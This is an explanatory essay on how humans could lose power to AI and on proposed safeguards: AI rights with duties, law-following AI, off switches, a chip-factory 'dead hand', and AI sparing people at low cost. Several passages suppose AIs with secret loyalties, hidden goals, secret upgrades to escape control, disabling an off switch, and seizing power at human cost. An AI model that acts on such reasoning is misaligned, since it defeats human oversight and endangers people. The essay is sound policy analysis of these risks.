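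People's share of capital could also shrink without theft if the law let AIs own property. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all capital, and all capital earns 20% a year. The AIs reinvest all their earnings, while people spend half of theirs. AI capital then grows by 20% a year and people's capital by 10%, and after about 53 years the AIs own half of everything. People are also about 150 times richer by then, so they might not object.

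Davidson doubts that competition would push AIs to own capital, because a person could let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors defended the paper's conclusion but agreed that AI rights were the most important assumption. The author expected limits on those rights to break down first.

Ownership may not guarantee control, either. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. He also mentions kings, who once had absolute power and became figureheads.

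The kings are a poor example of a loss that nobody noticed, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled abroad after an invasion in 1688. The aristocrats fit the argument better, but they stayed rich for generations, which is closer to the comfortable retirement that Hanson describes than to ruin.

### Rulers who live on oil

A government that taxes people has a reason to keep them productive and fairly cooperative. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it has less need to bargain with taxpayers.

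Suppose a ruler collects 100 in taxes, and unrest would cut this by 40%. Granting people some rights would prevent the unrest and cost the ruler 20, so the rights are worth granting. If oil now brings in 900 and taxes only 10, the same unrest would cost the ruler only 4, which is less than the cost of the rights, so they are no longer worth granting. However, a threat to the oilfields or to the ruler's life could still make them worthwhile.

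Political scientists disagree about whether oil helps authoritarian governments survive. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that earlier studies might have mistaken the effects of other lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with its own past, which removes differences that never change. They found no sign that oil and other resources held back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected and eight might have suffered.

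Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found different results before and after 1980. They counted a country as an oil producer if its oil was worth at least $100 per person a year. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. With a threshold of $500 per person, their rate was five times that of oil producers.

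They also criticize the count of 53 countries because it has no comparison group. Most of those countries became more democratic, but countries without much oil made far more progress. Similarly, recovery after taking a drug does not show that the drug works if untreated patients recover faster.

A plausible cause of the change around 1980 is that governments had begun taking more of the profit from oil. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, most often between 1973 and 1976. Oil seems to have held back democracy only after the money began going to rulers, as would be expected if the rentier argument is right.

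The raw comparison may partly reflect other events, such as the end of Soviet control over eastern European countries that had little oil. But Andersen and Ross still find a strong effect after comparing each country with its own past and adjusting for worldwide changes in each year, which makes their account more convincing for recent decades. Their account is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it is much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse if it stopped needing taxpayers.

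### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier argument to AI. They argue that if AI produces most of a country's wealth, companies gain little by employing people, and governments gain little by educating them or keeping them healthy. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies came to provide as large a share elsewhere as oil does in these countries, governments would depend more on those companies and less on everyone else.

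The paper predicts that AI will have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human officials and soldiers. AI could keep improving and replace those officials and soldiers too. But private companies might keep most of the profit from AI, as foreign companies once did with oil. The government would then still need to bargain, but with the companies instead of its citizens.

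Oil states have also treated their people very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
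| Where the oil money went | Rapidly growing public services | Mostly the president's small circle |

Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute such differences to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat spent money to win people over, even though they did not need those people's taxes. The rulers of both countries had largely stopped needing their people, so the people's power to do harm may account for much of the difference.

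Norway did well because it already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it discovered oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided this. These cases count against the idea that governments always abandon people they no longer need. But Norway's government still needs soldiers and officials, who would probably refuse to help it if it cancelled elections.

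### Soldiers who can refuse orders

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown. Refusal protects people only if enough soldiers refuse and the ruler cannot easily replace them.

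Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that its users do not notice.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is unusually good at tasks such as hacking and planning a coup.

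According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the risk of a coup is greatest if one AI project is far ahead of the rest or an army uses fully autonomous systems. The head of an AI company could then be as dangerous as a general.

Automated police could also make revolt less likely to succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments watch people more closely and stop protests before they grow. This would weaken the threat of revolt, which seems to have helped Omanis. A ruler with automated forces might still need human repair crews for a while, but those crews are easier to watch than an entire army.

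Automation could instead make refusal more reliable. Human soldiers decide one by one, and many obey because they fear punishment or expect the others to obey. Copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice. If their developers had trained them to refuse illegal orders, the whole army might refuse at once. Forethought recommends that developers require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties.

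This depends on who can retrain the systems and whom they are supposed to serve. The second question is one of the main disagreements about gradual disempowerment. Davidson argues that it could be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to trustworthy AI, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Jan Kulveit replies that government AIs would have to be loyal to someone or something. If they served the government as an institution, its human leaders might end up approving whatever they proposed. If they served the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship.

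### Whether people would stop it in time

If people lose influence in one part of society, they could lose it in others too. A company that replaces its workers with AI may have more money to lobby and advertise against limits on doing so. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. Such influence can fail, as it did when many governments eventually restricted smoking.

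Davidson thinks a few leaders would keep control even if most people lost it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he asks why the dozens of people in charge of them would compete so hard that they lost power too. If their AI were trustworthy, it could warn them and help them reach a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what they intend.

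Another critic, in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked for a simple story in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AIs instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. This is a reasonable request, because shareholders who were getting poorer would have both a reason and the means to object. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that many readers accept the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. But these critics do not avoid them, because they are asking how changes in the economy, states and culture would combine.

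Davidson tries to write such a story himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of officials and executives who would have to agree. In his story, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. People come to believe that AIs deserve a growing share of resources, partly because this excuses what they are already doing. Leaders do not expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to stop. Davidson finds the story more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely on such a scale.

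It may not matter much to most people whether AIs or a few hundred humans controlled the economy and the army. Either way, everyone else would have lost the power to withhold work, money or obedience, and would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in control. Human rulers might, however, be more likely to have friends and relatives among the people they ruled.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organized resistance. He also points out that people act on what they expect. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists.

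He is right that a slow and unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance might fail, and it could encourage governments to automate their police sooner, much as Native American victories encouraged the United States to build a larger army. Davidson suggests that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI to help them. However, people might lose the power to strike or revolt over taxes before the evidence is clear, because strikes work only while employers need workers and tax revolts work only while the government needs taxes.

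## What could bind AI once it neither needs nor fears humans

An AI that did not need people's work, money or obedience, and that people could no longer harm, would have little to lose by breaking the rules. Unless other AIs punished it, only its own reluctance to break the rules would restrain it.

Proposals for protecting people either try to keep AI out of this position or rely on its reluctance.

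| Proposal | Effect on the AI's reasons to keep the rules | When it must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI, paired with duties | Makes trade worth more and gives AI property to lose | Before AI could reliably defeat people |
| AI built to obey the law | Increases its reluctance | Before AI could resist retraining |
| Human control of something AI needs | Makes a fight riskier and more expensive | Before AI could replace what people control |
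| Relying on the low cost of sparing people | None, but slight reluctance is enough if there is little to gain | Before AI takes power, since people could not change its values afterwards |

### Rights that give AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have contract rights. But contracts would be of little use to an AI if its owner or a government could take whatever it earned, so it would also need property rights. It would need the right to sue for injuries as well, because an offer from someone who can legally destroy you is more like a threat. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned.

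They would withhold three rights that people often have:

- A right to self-improvement could let AIs become much stronger very quickly. People who expected this would have less reason to honour the AIs' other rights.
- A right to reproduce could let AIs outnumber people many times over, since an AI can copy itself almost instantly.
- A right to privacy could let AIs develop new abilities in secret. It would also make it harder for either side to judge who would win a war.

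The paper takes no firm position on whether AI should be able to vote. Immigrants and foreign companies often have secure contracts in countries where they cannot vote, because a government that taxed away everything they earned would lose the benefits of trading with them.

The rights would come with duties. An AI might have to accept human oversight of any improvement to its abilities, and the law could forbid it from buying weapons or political influence. It might also have to keep records of how it used computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

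Salib and Goldstein think penalties should depend on how much a violation helps an AI escape control, even if the violation has not yet hurt anyone. If control of the world would be worth $1 trillion to an AI, a secret upgrade that raises its chance of gaining control by one percentage point is worth $10 billion to it. If regulators catch half of such upgrades and can only impose fines, the fine must be more than $20 billion to deter the AI. An AI that owns $5 billion cannot pay that much, and one rich enough to pay could also afford more upgrades.

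### When rights make AI more dangerous

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderate-power AI received them, used them to become much stronger, and ended up as a high-power AI with nothing to lose from attacking people and nothing to gain from trading with them. People would then face a war they could not win, although they might have won an earlier one.

They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall. In their model, a moderate-power AI without rights attacks people, so the worst that rights can do is delay the war and make it more destructive. Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely the earlier war is. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of surviving a war now and no chance against a high-power AI. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves people's odds as long as the AI is less than 50% likely to become high-power. But if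 war is only 40% likely without rights, people already have an 80% chance of surviving, so rights help only if the AI is less than 20% likely to become high-power.

The first two conditions are also not unusual. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have rights by the time they reach moderate power, and an AI with money can buy chips that make it more capable. Safety would therefore depend mostly on the duties. A ban on weapons would not stop an AI from spending its earnings on robots, mines and chip factories until it no longer needed people. A broader ban might, but it would also stop much of the trade the rights were meant to encourage. The courts that enforced the duties would also have less power over the AI as it grew.

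Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, because the offer is more convincing while people could still simply control the AI. The main argument against acting early is that the rights might be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein reply that a frightening incident, such as a failed takeover, would unite people against AI rights. But an AI that gained power slowly and legally might never cause such an incident.

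Some supporters of AI rights make a broader moral case, noting that most people would be horrified by a plan to engineer children to serve their parents and to rewrite the minds of any who wanted something else. If AIs have similarly sophisticated minds, these supporters argue, running on chips is not a good reason to treat them that way. They would accept a future in which people had little influence, as long as AIs did not kill or rob them. They add that an AI with legal ways to pursue its goals has less reason to hide those goals.

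Yudkowsky and Soares answer arguments of this kind in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their online supplement. They say they do care about other beings' values, but do not expect AIs to fulfil those values. The moral case is also about what people owe AIs, and AIs that deserved rights might still rob people. Legal freedom would remove only some reasons for deception. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could make more if it owned a factory, and more still if it also secretly evaded taxes.

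AI rights could delay or hasten the point at which AI no longer needs or fears people, but they would not protect people afterwards. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AIs considered for rights are already high-power, it makes no difference whether people grant them rights.

### AI built to obey the law

Another approach is to make AI want to obey the law even when it could get away with breaking it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever doing so is worth the risk. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit. Fines and lawsuits can influence a henchman through its owner, but only while the owner has reason to fear them.

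O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so a few laws no longer need to be translated into computer code, as legal scholars once imagined. They would give AI a general motive to obey the law, and expect it to find the laws that apply, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their proposal would give AIs legal duties but, unlike Salib and Goldstein's, would not require giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether existing law has anything similar and whether the idea is technically feasible.

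O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI obeys the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and are unsure how much further the duty should go. The case is strongest for AI that does government work, because officials and the state often have immunity from lawsuits. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in government might first have to show that it follows the law. The idea is still developing, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to record a consensus.

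In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version of the proposal, a critic objects that the law adds little because an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously a good idea. But people disagree about what they want, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratically passed laws have a legitimacy that a developer's choice of values lacks.

A harder problem is which law the AI should follow once it can influence legislation.

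| Law the AI follows | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The law as it stands today | People can correct bad laws | AI can lawfully help to rewrite it |
| The law as it stood on a fixed date | AI gains nothing by rewriting it | People cannot correct it either |
| Today's law, minus any changes AI helped to make | People can correct bad laws, and AI gains nothing by rewriting them | AI may have helped with nearly every new law |

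An AI that always obeys the current law could still propose a tax that slowly transferred land from people to machines, help pass it, and then collect it honestly. In New Zealand, a statute authorized the confiscation of Māori land, so an official who cared only about obeying statutes would have helped take it. Constitutional law does not always prevent such laws. In *Lone Wolf*, the US Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to set aside a treaty.

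The earlier version of the proposal defined laws as "human-originating rules", which suggests the third option. But if AI drafts the bills, advises the legislators and writes much of what voters read, it may be impossible to tell which rules originated with people. A ban on lobbying by AI might help for a while, though a legislature could repeal it on an AI's advice.

Developers would also have to instil the motive before they could check that it was strong enough, because a cautious henchman and a truly law-abiding AI behave alike while punishment still works. Similarly, the kingdom with no scruples and the kingdom with strong ones both kept their treaties when the odds were even.

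Law-following AI therefore relies on institutions to decide what the AI should do, and on the AI's values to make it comply. This gives up the hope that people could live safely with AI without settling what it valued. It may still be easier than giving AI the full range of human values, because people could keep arguing about those values and passing laws, and the AI would only have to respect the laws.

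### Control over something AI needs

People could instead try to keep AI afraid of them. Some activists want a global off switch, a set of linked procedures that could shut down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics doubt this is feasible, but Salib and Goldstein reply that a switch that only sometimes worked could still deter an attack.

Suppose an AI can keep what it has by leaving people alone, or attack them for a chance to gain everything. If it attacks and the off switch works, it loses everything.

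| AI already has | AI could take from people | Switch deters an attack if its chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all resources | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

An unreliable switch may therefore be enough to protect people who own little, but not people who own most of the world. The calculation assumes that people would use the switch only if the AI attacked. If the AI expected them to use it even if it did not attack, it would have reason to disable the switch as soon as it could.

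Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would automatically cripple production of advanced AI chips if AI seized power. They compare it to Dead Hand, a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. People could manage fairly well without advanced AI chips, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

An AI that lost its chip factories could keep running on its existing chips. If those chips lasted five years and rebuilding the factories took eight, it would have no working chips for three years. If rebuilding took four, it would grow more slowly for a while but never run out. It could shorten any gap by stockpiling chips, building factories in secret or learning to run on ordinary hardware. A self-sufficient AI could by definition make its own replacement chips, so to restrain it this way, people would have to be able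 to destroy its factories and stop it from building more.

Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end its own energy shortage, which also suggests that people's control of any one input will not last. They hope that people will become more capable too, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers. They expect AIs to help develop such technology if it makes people better workers, but an AI that no longer needed human workers would not have that reason to help.

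Whoever controlled an input would also gain power. A company or government that could switch off every rival's AI might itself stop needing anyone's cooperation.

### The low cost of sparing people

Even if people had no leverage left, AI might leave them alone because it would lose very little by doing so. Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept those losses. It might also spare people because it expected to meet aliens who cared about them and would reward it.

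In the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI would spare Earth's sunlight only if it wanted to, however little it had to give up. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, but Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. An AI that did want people to live would need little of the Sun's energy to sustain them, since 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough to power every human body.

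This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to spare Earth only because the solar system is so large, but it does not show that AI will care about people too little to spare them. Several readers made this point about *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay on another site. One noted that the essay does not address the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that AI might care a little. Another suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and the founder asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most people would probably let the founder keep it, but an AI might not share their sense of fairness.

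Yudkowsky accepts that very slight concern for humans could be enough. But in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he says that making an AI care a little is as hard as making it care completely, because both require developers to direct its concern at the right thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Soares list ways a little concern could go wrong. An AI might edit people to suit its other preferences, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. A reader of the sunlight essay worries that an AI could just as easily develop a slight taste for cruelty.

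Slight concern for humans might also be too weak to make an AI give up even a small share of its resources for them. The online comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"* makes this objection. Suppose an AI could use 100 billion stars and values humanity's survival as much as one star. If saving humanity took a billionth of its resources, or 100 stars, the AI would let people die.

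An impatient AI could lose much more than a billionth of everything by waiting. If it discounts next year's gains by 1%, it loses about 0.08% of everything by waiting a month, roughly 800,000 times as much. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a slow takeover less attractive and a deal with people more attractive.

Competition could make an AI lose even more by protecting people. If two equal AIs each double in size every month and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival, and its share of their combined size falls from a half to a third. Both could pause and lose little if they trusted each other to do so.

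Greenblatt thinks an AI that had seized power would be about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, with about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. After adding the danger that an AI would kill people to take power, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. These are rough guesses. One reader who accepts the outline of the argument sees no more than a 10 to 15% chance that AI would care even a little.

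The argument from low cost depends on the AI's values even more directly than the case for law-following AI does. People would have no enforceable rights and would rely on what Hume called the laws of humanity.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects either fairly few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back if industrial expansion began to kill them. Sparing people would then take more resources, since the AI would have to guard against them. An AI that had nothing to fear from people could guard against them easily, so they would be in most danger from an AI that seized power while they could still threaten it.
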